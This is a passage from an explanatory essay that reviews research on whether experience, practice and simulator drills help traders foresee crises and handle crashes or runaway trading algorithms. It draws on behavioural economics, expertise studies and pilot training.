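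The combination matters because fast growth in lending alone was only a modest predictor. The result held when the researchers left out the 2008 global crisis, and also when they judged each boom only against earlier data. The United States met the conditions for households from 2002 to 2006. Using data that included booms in other countries, Greenwood and colleagues estimated the chance of an American crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006.

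This is good evidence that many crises are partly predictable, although it rests on only about 50 crises, many of them clustered in time. About 36% of the crises came without a boom of either kind in the previous three years, and most booms did not lead to a crisis within three years. Greenwood and colleagues argue that governments should still act on the warnings, for example by making banks hold more capital, unless false alarms are extremely costly.

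A trading desk can do less with such a warning. A desk that stopped trading when the American signal first appeared in 2002 would have waited five years for the crisis. The signal also would not have warned of the Flash Crash or Knight's faulty router, because neither began with a lending boom.

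## What do people learn from living through a crash?

Many traders will never work through a financial crisis. Those who do might take smaller risks from then on. They might also recognise the next crash sooner or handle it better.

Suppose the market maker's position reaches 40,000 shares, as in the first section. A cautious trader would probably have set a tight limit beforehand. A trader who was better at recognising a crash would realise that the whole market was selling. But neither would necessarily know whether to stop the algorithm at once or sell the shares gradually, and that decision could determine how much the firm lost.

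### What quiet years teach

Traders also learn from years without a crash, which can mislead them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between gambles for small amounts of money. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average.

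Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. In all six problems, the students who pressed the buttons chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the other group did, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

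The students who pressed buttons typically stopped after only about 15 presses in total, so many never saw the rare outcome. In a problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of 25 students never saw that win. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Small samples also lead more people to underestimate a rare event than to overestimate it. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the event has a 10% chance. On average they should see it twice, but about 392 will see it once or never, and about 323 will see it three times or more. Recent draws also mattered more, as the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half predicted 59%.

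Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the students had judged what they saw sensibly. To someone who has never seen the large loss, the choice seems to be between losing 3 points and losing nothing. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the data using prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice in which people give small probabilities too much weight. When they used the odds each student had observed, the theory fitted the choices about as well as it fitted those of students who had read the odds. In a replication with 46 students, participants' estimates of the frequencies they had seen were also very accurate.

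Later evidence mostly supports this explanation but suggests it is incomplete. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When people could decide how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Such sampling error was the largest cause of the gap, but a gap remained even when people had seen the outcomes about as often as the true odds implied. The gap was also much smaller when both options were risky than when one was safe.

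A trader who has worked for ten years without seeing a crash is in much the same position as a student who never drew the large loss. Nothing is wrong with the trader's reasoning, and better information could help. It is less clear how much seeing a few crashes helps.

Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested whether a rare loss has more influence when it is also the worst possible outcome. People chose repeatedly between losing 4 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 40, and after each choice they saw what both options would have paid. Late in the experiment, after many chances to see the large loss, they still took the gamble 79% of the time. Other people took a similar gamble 91% of the time when the rare bad outcome was only a failure to win. An extreme outcome therefore has more influence, but not enough to cancel the effect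 of its rarity.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, and nobody's job depended on the result. A trader who has lost a bonus or seen a firm close may remember that loss far better than a student remembers losing 40 points.

### Practice in the same market

Gambles with fixed odds also leave out other traders, whose buying and selling helps to cause a crash. Economists have studied this in laboratory markets, where they know what an asset is worth. For example, a share might pay an average dividend of 10 cents in each of 15 periods and then become worthless, so it is worth $1.50 at the start and 10 cents just before the last dividend. People in such markets often push the price far above this value, and the price then collapses.

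*Description and experience* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2016) says that Smith, Suchanek and Williams were surprised by these bubbles, which they reported in 1988. The bubbles usually shrink or disappear when the same people repeat the same market a few times. People who have traded through a bubble and its collapse are less likely to create another, which suggests that they learn from the experience.

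Perhaps not everyone needs that experience. In *Bubbles and Experience* (Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore, 2003), six people traded together for three rounds, and then newcomers replaced two or four of them. The published version found that bubbles were much smaller even when experienced traders were in the minority. On this evidence, a few experienced traders could steady a market made up mostly of beginners.

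The result may depend on how the newcomers arrive. In *Bubbles and Experience*, the group had three rounds to learn before anyone new joined. *Bubbles and Experience: An Experiment with a Steady Inflow of New Traders* brought in new people throughout, who made up either a third or two-thirds of the market. In that study, bubbles had not shrunk significantly by the third repetition. Real markets are more like the second study, since people keep joining and leaving the business.

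Results from laboratory markets often fail to replicate, but the benefit of repetition has replicated. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) ran 166 new markets with 1,544 participants to check 17 results from four well-known studies. Only 3 of the 14 results originally reported as significant replicated. FORRT's database of replications lists the effect of experience as a successful replication, in the entry *Thar She Blows*. Prices were substantially closer to the asset's true value when people repeated the market.

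### When the market changes

Repeating the same market is the easiest test of what people have learned. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) ran a harder test with people whose experience had already brought prices into line with the asset's value. When they made the dividends much more uncertain and greatly increased the cash available to traders, the bubble came back.

Hussam and colleagues also let people repeat the new, more difficult market, and bubbles still occasionally formed in the third session. The researchers concluded that experience can eliminate bubbles only if the market's conditions stay the same, within certain limits.

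More cash and less certain dividends easily misled experienced traders, so they had probably learned how prices behaved in one particular market, rather than how to recognise overpricing in general. For real crashes, this matters more than the fact that repetition worked, because real markets don't repeat themselves so exactly, as fund managers who remembered 1998 discovered in August 2007.

Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, found that bubbles can persist even when the market stays the same. Groups of six students traded an asset that paid a dividend of either 10 points or nothing, with equal chances, while cash earned 4% interest. The average dividend was 5 points, so the asset was worth 5 ÷ 0.04 = 125 points. Each group played three rounds. The students knew only that each round would last between 25 and 40 periods, after which the experimenters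 would buy back the assets at their fair value. The average prices were far too high in every round:

| What traders knew about the value of 125 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had to work it out | 705 | 717 | 684 |
| They learned it after each round | 552 | 564 | 448 |
| They knew it from the start | 583 | 540 | 500 |

Even in the groups that knew the true value from the start, the average price was at least twice that value in all 9 markets in the first round and in 6 of the 9 in the third. Bubbles also began earlier in later rounds. The students may have learned that prices would rise and bought sooner to profit.

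In a second experiment, students only forecast prices, and computers traded on their forecasts. Prices rose and crashed in all three rounds, with no improvement. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber think their results differ from earlier ones because their rounds were longer, had no fixed end, or both. Shares have no fixed end either, so the experimental market is arguably more realistic than those in earlier experiments. Still, three rounds is not many, and they accept that bubbles might disappear after more rounds.

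### More caution

Lejarraga and colleagues describe the best-known evidence from outside the laboratory, a 2011 study by Malmendier and Nagel that used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through a severe economic shock, such as the Great Depression, invested more cautiously. They were less likely to own shares, and those who did put less of their money into them. Recent shocks had more effect than distant ones.

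People who grew up in the Depression differ from later generations in many other ways, so surveys can't easily show that the crash itself made them cautious. Lejarraga and colleagues therefore assigned 200 people at random to different market histories. Each person divided €100 between a safe account and a fund that followed the Spanish share index, using real monthly returns from 1999 to 2013 with disguised dates. Some people invested through the crash at the start of that period, while others entered after it. Two further groups joined much later and saw the earlier prices only on a graph, either with the crash or without it. The table gives the average share of their money that people put into the fund over the final 73 months, when all four groups were investing:

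| How people learned about earlier prices | Crash included | Crash left out |
|---|---|---|
| By investing month by month | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| From a graph | 37.1% | 38.1% |

People who had invested through the crash were somewhat more cautious than those who had started after it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the crash on a graph made practically no difference. The clearest result was that people who had invested month by month took less risk than people who had studied a graph, whether or not they had seen the crash. A further experiment suggested that differences in how much money the groups had by then did not fully explain this.

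When the researchers turned the price history upside down, so that the crash became a boom, people who had invested through the boom put 24.8% into the fund, compared with 16.2% for those who had missed it, a statistically significant difference. Experience can therefore make people bolder as well as more careful. This is a concern because many financial crises follow several years of rising prices, when most of traders' recent experience is of those rising prices.

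The graph's weak effect is also a reason to doubt that better information can replace experience. The students in Haifa did take a rare loss seriously when they read its exact odds. A graph shows that a crash happened but not how likely another is, so a firm that wants its traders to take crashes seriously may need to give them the odds as well as the history.

In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues asked financial professionals to think about either a boom or a bust, then gave them investment tasks with real money. Those who had thought about a bust were substantially less willing to take risks. Even a reminder of a crash can therefore change professionals' behaviour for a short time, but the study did not measure how long the effects of a real crash last.

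The real crash of March 2020 produced a similar result. Finance professionals who took part in investment experiments during the crash invested 12% less than professionals had in December 2019. They were no more pessimistic about the asset's price and even considered the asset less risky, so they apparently invested less because they had become less willing to take risks.

### Does caution mean better judgment?

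A cautious trader may lose less in the next crash without being any better at predicting it. *Risk-Taking and Asymmetric Learning in Boom and Bust Markets* reports an experiment in which the researchers could calculate what people should believe. People who had learned in a falling market drew more pessimistic conclusions than others from the same information. Their pessimism was a systematic error, although it would have looked like foresight if prices had then collapsed.

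Greenwood and Nagel's 2009 study of American mutual funds comes closer to testing whether experience helps people recognise a bubble. Around the peak of the technology bubble, younger managers were more heavily invested in technology shares, relative to the benchmarks for their type of fund, than older managers were. They also tended to buy after prices had risen, which the older managers did not. These findings fit the idea that experience helps, but age is only a rough measure of experience. The older managers may also have avoided technology companies because they were unfamiliar with them rather than because they thought the shares were overpriced.

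There is even less evidence that experience improves what people do once a crash has begun. None of these studies compared the decisions of traders who had worked through 2008 with those of newcomers during a later crash. People in the laboratory markets had a minute or more to make each decision, and none had to supervise an algorithm.

Caution can be costly, as it was for the funds that missed part of the rebound in August 2007. It can also deepen a fall when many people turn cautious at once. In the first experiment by Lejarraga and colleagues, nearly all investors, including those who had not experienced the crash, tended to put more into shares after prices rose and less after they fell.

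However, caution may be the right response to a fault in the firm's own system. At Knight, someone who had been through a similar failure might have disconnected the router sooner, without waiting for an explanation. The studies of investors don't test this directly, because they measure how much money people put at risk, not how soon they press a kill switch.

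## Can handling crashes become an expert skill?

An expert at handling crashes would recognise the next one sooner and respond better, which takes more than caution. Psychologists have long disagreed about when experience produces that kind of skill. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to settle the matter in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They had spent much of their careers studying intuitive judgment, Kahneman showing that it goes wrong and Klein showing how well experts use it. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

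### When does experience produce skill?

Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who usually considered only one course of action. A commander recognised what kind of fire it was, thought of a response and imagined carrying it out. The commander used the plan if it seemed to work, and otherwise changed it or considered the next most plausible idea.

Kahneman had a less encouraging experience early on, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidates.

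Kahneman and Klein both think expert intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings to mind something the expert has learned. People can develop it only if the environment offers valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what will happen or which action will work. They must also get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A burning building probably shows some sign of weakness before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Picking shares doesn't meet the first condition. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, people would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein therefore say that predicting the price of an individual share is very nearly a "zero-validity" task.

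A cue can be valid without predicting the outcome every time. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at spotting favourable bets. So uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a trader from becoming an expert.

Misleading feedback is a more serious obstacle. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives weather forecasting as his example of a kind environment. Kahneman and Klein repeat his story of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century doctor had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them himself and his hunches kept coming true.

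Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, among others, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and what they were judging stayed the same while they judged it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that expertise in decision-making is real but develops only under particular conditions.

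Stockbrokers' poor record at predicting prices is less of an argument against human oversight than it seems, because someone who oversees an algorithm doesn't have to predict them. If an algorithm that should never hold more than a few hundred shares holds 40,000, something is wrong whether the price is about to rise or fall.

Skill at one part of a job also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Nurses, doctors and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are expert at some of their tasks and not at others. A trader who reads the order book well may be bad at diagnosing a faulty router, and may not realise it, because confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right.

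### How much does practice explain?

The psychologist Anders Ericsson also emphasised deliberate practice, which means structured activity designed to improve performance. An ordinary day of watching algorithms doesn't count, but rehearsing how to disconnect a router does if someone times each attempt and points out mistakes.

In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 157 results from studies of more than 11,000 people to test how much such practice matters. Differences in practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) gives the overall figure as about 12%.

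The result for professions describes differences between people, not how much each person gained from practice, so it is less discouraging for training traders than it seems. Suppose a firm gives all its traders ten hours of drills in stopping a runaway algorithm, and their average time falls from four minutes to one. Because they all practised equally, practice explains none of the remaining differences between them, even though it cut their average time by three-quarters. Macnamara (2016) also acknowledges, in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, that part of the unexplained variation presumably comes from unreliable measurements. The evidence counts against assuming that the trader with the most practice will be the best, but it doesn't show that training fails.

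### Are some traders really skilled?

If short-term prices were completely unpredictable, nobody could keep making money from them except by luck. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, using records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average year, about 450,000 individuals bought and sold the same share on the same day at least once.

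The researchers ranked these day traders by their returns in one year and measured how they did in the next. The top 500 then earned an average of 0.379% a day after costs, while the lowest-ranked group lost 0.289% a day. For these figures, the researchers assumed that traders paid heavily discounted commissions. At the maximum legal commission, the top 500 still earned 0.241% a day.

Luck can't easily explain this. Among people who day-traded in two consecutive years, 20.0% made money in the first year and 19.6% in the second. If the two results were independent, 3.9% (0.200 × 0.196) would have made money in both years, but 6.6% did.

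Such skill is rare, however. Barber and colleagues estimate that at most about 4,000 people, fewer than 1% of day traders, could reliably expect to profit the following year. If traders paid the maximum commission, only about 1,000 could.

The study shows that very short-term trading is not quite a zero-validity task, at least for a few people, but it doesn't establish that they learned to read the market. The best traders did particularly well in small or volatile shares and around earnings announcements, so they may have had private information or reacted faster to news. Barber and colleagues cite their earlier finding that Taiwanese day traders do learn, but slowly and at considerable cost.

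Experienced traders can look skilled as a group even if none of them has learned anything, because unsuccessful traders leave. *Financial Speculators' Underperformance* describes a model in which most newcomers lose money and soon stop, while those who do well trade more. Suppose 100 people start trading and 20 have a natural talent for it. After five years, 60 of the untalented traders and 2 of the talented ones have left. Talented traders now make up 18 of the remaining 38, or 47%, up from 20%. The remaining traders will outperform a new group of beginners on average, although nobody has improved.

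Barber and colleagues reduced this problem by identifying the best traders before measuring their later returns. Studies that compare veterans with beginners at a single point in time can't as easily tell whether veterans do better because they learned or because weaker traders quit.

### Gut feelings and steady nerves

Several research teams have looked for physical signs of expertise in traders. Lo and Repin (2001), in *The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing*, attached sensors to ten professional traders who mostly traded currencies at a financial institution in Boston. The sensors recorded sweating, pulse, breathing and temperature while each trader worked normally for 49 to 83 minutes. The researchers then compared readings taken during market events, such as sudden price changes, with readings from quieter times.

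The five less experienced traders reacted to more kinds of event than the five highly experienced traders, with eleven statistically significant comparisons versus two. But the highly experienced traders still reacted when prices became volatile.

Lo and Repin call their findings only suggestive because they studied so few people. Counting significant results is also a weak way to compare two groups, since it doesn't directly test the difference between them. Nothing like a crash happened during any of the sessions.

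In *Emotion regulation and trader expertise*, Fenton-O’Creevy, Lins and colleagues (2012) followed 28 market makers at banks in London and Copenhagen and collected 141 usable days of heart recordings. They measured rapid variation in heart rate, which they took as a sign that a person was regulating emotion well from moment to moment. This variation was higher in more experienced traders and lower on days when investors expected US share prices to be volatile.

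If the difference came from learning, the traders learned slowly, because a difference of one standard deviation in the readings corresponded to about 15 years of experience. Age probably doesn't explain the difference, since this kind of variation normally declines as people get older. But Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues could not rule out that people who regulated their emotions poorly had left the job. They also had too few traders to test whether experience helps people cope with volatile markets, which is the most relevant question for crashes.

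Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, studied 18 men at a hedge fund. They call the men's work high-frequency trading, but the traders made the decisions themselves and held positions for anything from seconds to a few hours. Each man silently counted his heartbeats without feeling for a pulse, and the researchers scored his accuracy as

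$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{|\text{actual} - \text{counted}|}{\text{average of the two}}\right)$$

A man who counts 40 beats when his heart has beaten 50 times is wrong by 10, which is about 22% of the average of the two numbers, so he scores about 78 out of 100. The traders averaged 78.2, compared with 66.9 for 48 men of similar age who didn't trade. Traders with higher scores tended to have made more money over the previous year and to have lasted longer in the business. The scores accounted for about 27% of the variation in profit among 16 of the traders, and about 34% of the variation in years of experience among all 18.

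Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders with poor awareness of their bodies are less likely to survive in the markets. The five most junior traders averaged 68.7 on the test of this awareness, close to the non-traders' score, while the eight most senior averaged 85.3 and varied less. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but the researchers tested everyone at about the same stage of the study and did not observe who left. The traders might instead have become better at the task over the years.

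The men's scores on a second heartbeat test, in which they judged whether a series of tones matched their pulse, were unrelated to profit or survival. The researchers accept that they couldn't establish cause. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* argues that brain research makes the link more believable, but concedes that the correlation alone could have arisen by chance.

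If survival does explain these differences, a firm could do more by choosing the right people than by training them. *Good Thinking or Gut Feeling?* (Thoma, White and colleagues, 2015) found that traders were better than other bank staff and people outside finance at resisting an obvious but wrong answer. That habit could help someone tempted to dismiss a crash as a typing error, but firms may simply hire people who already have it.

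*Intuition, expertise and emotion in the decision making of investment bank traders* (Vohra and Fenton-O’Creevy, 2014) draws on interviews with 118 traders at four investment banks, which give some idea of what traders think they have learned. Experienced high performers tended to attribute their gut feelings to experience and to check them against other evidence. Weaker performers either dismissed intuition or described it as mysterious. Novices often coped with strong emotions by leaving the desk or hiding their feelings, whereas experts were more likely to put a loss in perspective or tolerate the discomfort.

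One expert recalled keeping his positions while his desk was down nearly $100 million and the chief executive was calling. The positions made more money the next year than they had lost. That outcome could reflect good judgment or luck. A trader who had held on just as calmly and lost even more would probably not have been in the study as an expert.

Staying calm helps only if the trader understands the situation. Funds that held their positions through August 2007 recovered most of their losses, but waiting would have been ruinous at Knight. Vohra and Fenton-O'Creevy themselves warn that traders who can't bear to admit a mistake may stick with a bad decision for too long.

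### Which oversight tasks can people learn?

None of these studies measured how well people oversee algorithms, but the conditions for expertise can still help show where that skill is likely to develop.

| Task | Cues | Feedback | Opportunities to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a fault in the firm's own system | Often clear, such as a position far above its limit | Usually soon, once engineers find the fault | Many small faults, but few serious ones |
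| Responding to a sudden market-wide fall | Some useful signs, but others mislead | Prices respond within minutes, but the cause may stay unclear for months | Perhaps one or two large falls in a decade, and many smaller ones |
| Recognising a building financial crisis | Weak signs, such as fast growth in both lending and prices | Often years late and hard to interpret | On average, 0.4 crises in ten years in one country, if they come once in 25 years |

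Faults in a firm's own system offer the most practice. At the energy trading firm that Leaver and Reader studied, staff reported about three incidents every two working days. These reports show that minor trouble can be common even where disasters are rare, but not how often a trader practises using a kill switch, because most of the incidents did not involve runaway algorithms.

A trader who stops an algorithm still gets incomplete feedback, because nobody sees what would have happened had it kept running. An unnecessary stop may seem to have prevented a loss. The firm can partly solve this by running the day's market data through the algorithm afterwards and counting how many more shares it would have bought.

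When the cues are very clear, though, the task may not need an expert. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms do better than people in highly predictable settings, where people fail through occasional lapses of attention. A computer can easily detect that a position has passed its limit. Human skill is more useful for working out whether the software or the market is at fault, and for deciding how to sell 40,000 unwanted shares.

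Sudden market-wide falls are harder to learn from. A trader who buys during a fall soon finds out whether the purchase made money, but not whether the decision was wise. If the price recovers because an exchange happened to pause trading, the trader may wrongly credit their own judgment.

The sceptics are largely right to doubt intuition about crises that are still building. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. A statistical rule has a better chance because it can detect weak cues and apply them consistently. As the figures on lending and prices showed, such rules can give useful warnings of a financial crisis even if an individual trader never learns to sense one.

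### Can small disturbances stand in for large ones?

Firefighters also cope with many rare emergencies. A commander may never have seen a fire in a particular kind of factory, but has often seen how flames spread and how a weakened building behaves. On Klein's account, the commander can combine lessons from common fires and imagine how a plan would work in the new one. Real experts may also notice when a situation fits no familiar pattern, and stop to think. Pilots seem to be a similar case, but it takes training trials to find out whether practising known emergencies prepares them for surprises.

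This transfer has limits. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the building's structural supports had unexpectedly been damaged. The firefighters had never had a chance to learn how such a building would behave.

Traders have plenty of small disturbances to learn from. In the earlier example based on the cubic law, an index moves by at least 5% about once every two years. If the law holds for somewhat smaller moves too, moves of at least 2.5% are eight times as common, at about four a year, or 40 in a ten-year career. Important news announcements also give traders practice in busy markets. The monthly American employment figures alone come out 120 times in ten years.

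But small disturbances are good practice for large ones only if the two share cues, and at least one important cue can differ. In Henrichs and colleagues' data, the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell usually widened before an ultrafast extreme event, but in the Flash Crash the E-mini's gap stayed very narrow. A trader who had learned from hundreds of small events to watch that gap might have been wrongly reassured during the crash.

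Feedback from small falls can also mislead. Suppose a trader buys whenever prices dip, and earns $10,000 on each of the first 39 dips because prices recover. The trader is now $390,000 ahead and has good reason to think the method works. On the fortieth dip, prices keep falling and the trader loses $2 million. More practice on dips that recover would make the trader more confident without preparing them for a crash.

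Markets also differ from fires because the way a fall develops depends on how other people respond to it. Enough other market makers may stay to steady the price in a small disturbance, but many leave at once in a large one. Laboratory traders who had learned to avoid bubbles also made mistakes when the experimenters changed the market's conditions. Skill with usual disturbances may therefore not carry over to unusual ones.

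Transfer is more plausible for faults in a firm's own system. Small and large faults require much the same first steps: noticing that the position is wrong, stopping the system and looking for the cause. Practice with small faults could make those steps routine before a serious one occurs. But transfer isn't automatic, as Knight showed when it failed to draw a wider lesson from its smaller loss in 2011.

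Trading firms' own records could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare traders with the same years of experience who had dealt with different numbers of small faults, partly because of the shifts they happened to work. They could then measure how quickly each trader noticed and stopped a serious fault of an unfamiliar kind. The comparison would have to include traders who have since left, and judge each decision by what the trader could have known at the time, not by whether it made money.

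A single firm probably couldn't run such a study. If one trader in fifty faces a serious fault each year, researchers would need about 5,000 trader-years of records to collect 100 cases. Testing whether small disturbances prepare people for market-wide crashes would be even harder, because everyone faces the same crash at once and each crash is different.

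## Can simulated crashes replace real ones in training?

Researchers who study real market crashes have to wait for them, and no two are the same. A simulator can put many people through the same crash in one afternoon and a different one the next week. Airlines use simulators to train pilots for engine failures because real ones are too rare and dangerous to learn from.

### Drills that pilots know too well

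In a 2013 study, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well this training prepares people. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in the form airlines use for practice, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised the study in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

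Geven's explanation was that pilots in ordinary drills know what is coming and when, so they practise the response without having to recognise the emergency first. A trading drill that began with "the router is faulty, disconnect it" would have the same weakness. Knight's staff would have practised disconnecting the router, which takes seconds, but not working out that they needed to.

The unfamiliar versions may simply have been harder, but surprise seems to matter too. In a separate experiment, 20 pilots had to recover a simulated aircraft both with and without warning, and they had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure without warning.

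### Practising with surprises

If predictable drills are the problem, less predictable ones might help. A study at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands tested this idea with twenty airline pilots. All of them practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and practised each failure several times in a row. The other ten got the failures in mixed pairs, with different timing. Before the first run of each pair, they knew only that something would go wrong.

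The main test combined the two failures at a different airport. One engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder became much less effective. Below about 80 knots, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from rolling if the good engine was running at high power. Nobody had taught the pilots that a safe landing therefore required either more speed or less power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group added power when they could no longer control the roll, which made the roll worse.

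Pilots who had varied practice did not identify the engine failure sooner, taking 22 seconds on average compared with 20.5 for the others. But they found the events easier to understand and used less power as they slowed down to land. In Endsley's terms, the practice seems to have improved their comprehension and projection more than their perception.

The groups were small. The pilots also took the test soon after practising, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The test included a surprise unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator whose reading gradually fell below the true speed. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify that fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice helped with a new combination of familiar problems, but the experiment didn't clearly show that it made people better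 at handling surprises in general.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Variable practice is superior to self-directed training for laparoscopic simulator training*, a randomised trial in keyhole surgery training, found that people who practised four basic tasks in random order, without knowing which came next, did better than those who directed their own training. The groups therefore differed in more than task order. For sports and other movement skills, two recent meta-analyses found too little evidence to recommend mixed practice in general.

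There is no pooled estimate for pilots either. In a review paid for by the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) concluded that a formal meta-analysis wasn't possible.

### Stop first, then think

Surprise can also make people forget what they have practised. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that a stronger startle was associated with slower thinking. However, the scenarios that startled pilots most were not the ones that slowed their thinking most, probably because the scenarios also differed in other ways, such as workload.

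Some airlines teach pilots a short memory aid for such moments. In one version, COOL, pilots calm down, observe the instruments, outline the problem and lead with a plan. *Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier trial, pilots who used COOL were more likely to take steps that kept a problem from getting worse.

The same pilots did less well at controlling the aircraft straight away, meeting an average of 55% of the criteria for a good immediate response, compared with 78% for pilots who hadn't learned COOL. In one scenario, cargo slid towards the tail and the nose pitched up sharply. Recordings were available for eight of the COOL users who let the nose rise too far. Five of them began calling out instrument readings before they had recovered, although their instructions were to fly the aircraft first.

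Piras and colleagues then tried a simpler routine, ABC (aviate, breathe, check). After the cargo scenario, pilots rated its usefulness at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.2 for COOL in the earlier trial. But the 13 pilots who learned ABC did not perform significantly better than the 12 who didn't, and they reported no less stress. Judging the training by the ratings alone would therefore have been misleading.

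Other training has been more effective. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study by Gillen in which targeted training helped flight crews keep control in both a sudden emergency at high altitude and a slower one at low altitude. Identifying the problem mattered most for success in the sudden emergency, while managing time was important in the slower one.

Stopping a runaway algorithm's orders is the equivalent of flying the aircraft first. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. A routine that starts with careful observation could encourage the same mistake, so a trading firm might do better to teach people to disconnect first, then breathe, then look for the cause.

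### Awareness and teamwork

Practising a fixed procedure can leave people less aware when conditions change. In one simulator experiment, people learned a procedure for flying a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to land. They had significantly less situation awareness when they flew an unusual pattern than when they flew a typical one.

Training awareness directly may work better. NASA's Dorrit Billman and her colleagues reported in 2025 that an online course improved pilots' monitoring and anticipation on initial measures. A trading firm could give everyone a similar course at little cost, but these early gains may not last or carry over to a real emergency.

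Airlines also train crews to work together. NASA began developing this training, called "crew resource management", in the late 1970s. United Airlines set up a programme with NASA's help, and many other airlines followed. Crews practise setting priorities, dividing up the work and avoiding distractions. Captains learn to lead firmly while encouraging junior colleagues to question them. The training's popularity shows that airlines valued it, but this is weaker evidence that it works than a fall in errors would be.

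Teamwork matters in trading too, since it helped catch most of the near misses that Leaver and Reader studied. A drill could show one person the rising position, another the falling market and a third the warning messages, then measure how long the group takes to connect the three.

### How quickly do unused skills fade?

Skills trained for a rare event have to last until the event happens. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. Scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, an average trainee would fall from the 50th percentile of the scores recorded right after training to about the 17th.

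Mental skills faded by 1.15 standard deviations and physical skills by 0.75, and accuracy faded more than speed. However, half of the results came from gaps of between a day and a week, and only three from gaps of more than a year, so they are a poor guide to how much people forget between annual drills.

In four of the results, people took the later test under different conditions from the first, and their scores fell by about 2.1 standard deviations, more than twice the usual loss. Four results are far too few to rely on, but they are a reason to hold trading drills at the desks and on the screens people would use in an emergency.

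*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gives better estimates for long gaps, based on 457 reports. People lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice, and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. If training raised the share of emergency steps that a trader gets right from 40% to 80%, that share would fall to 60% after 6.5 months at the average rate. With one drill a year, the trader would be below 60% for almost half of each year. The estimates cover skills that are partly physical, so purely mental skills such as diagnosing a fault may fade faster.

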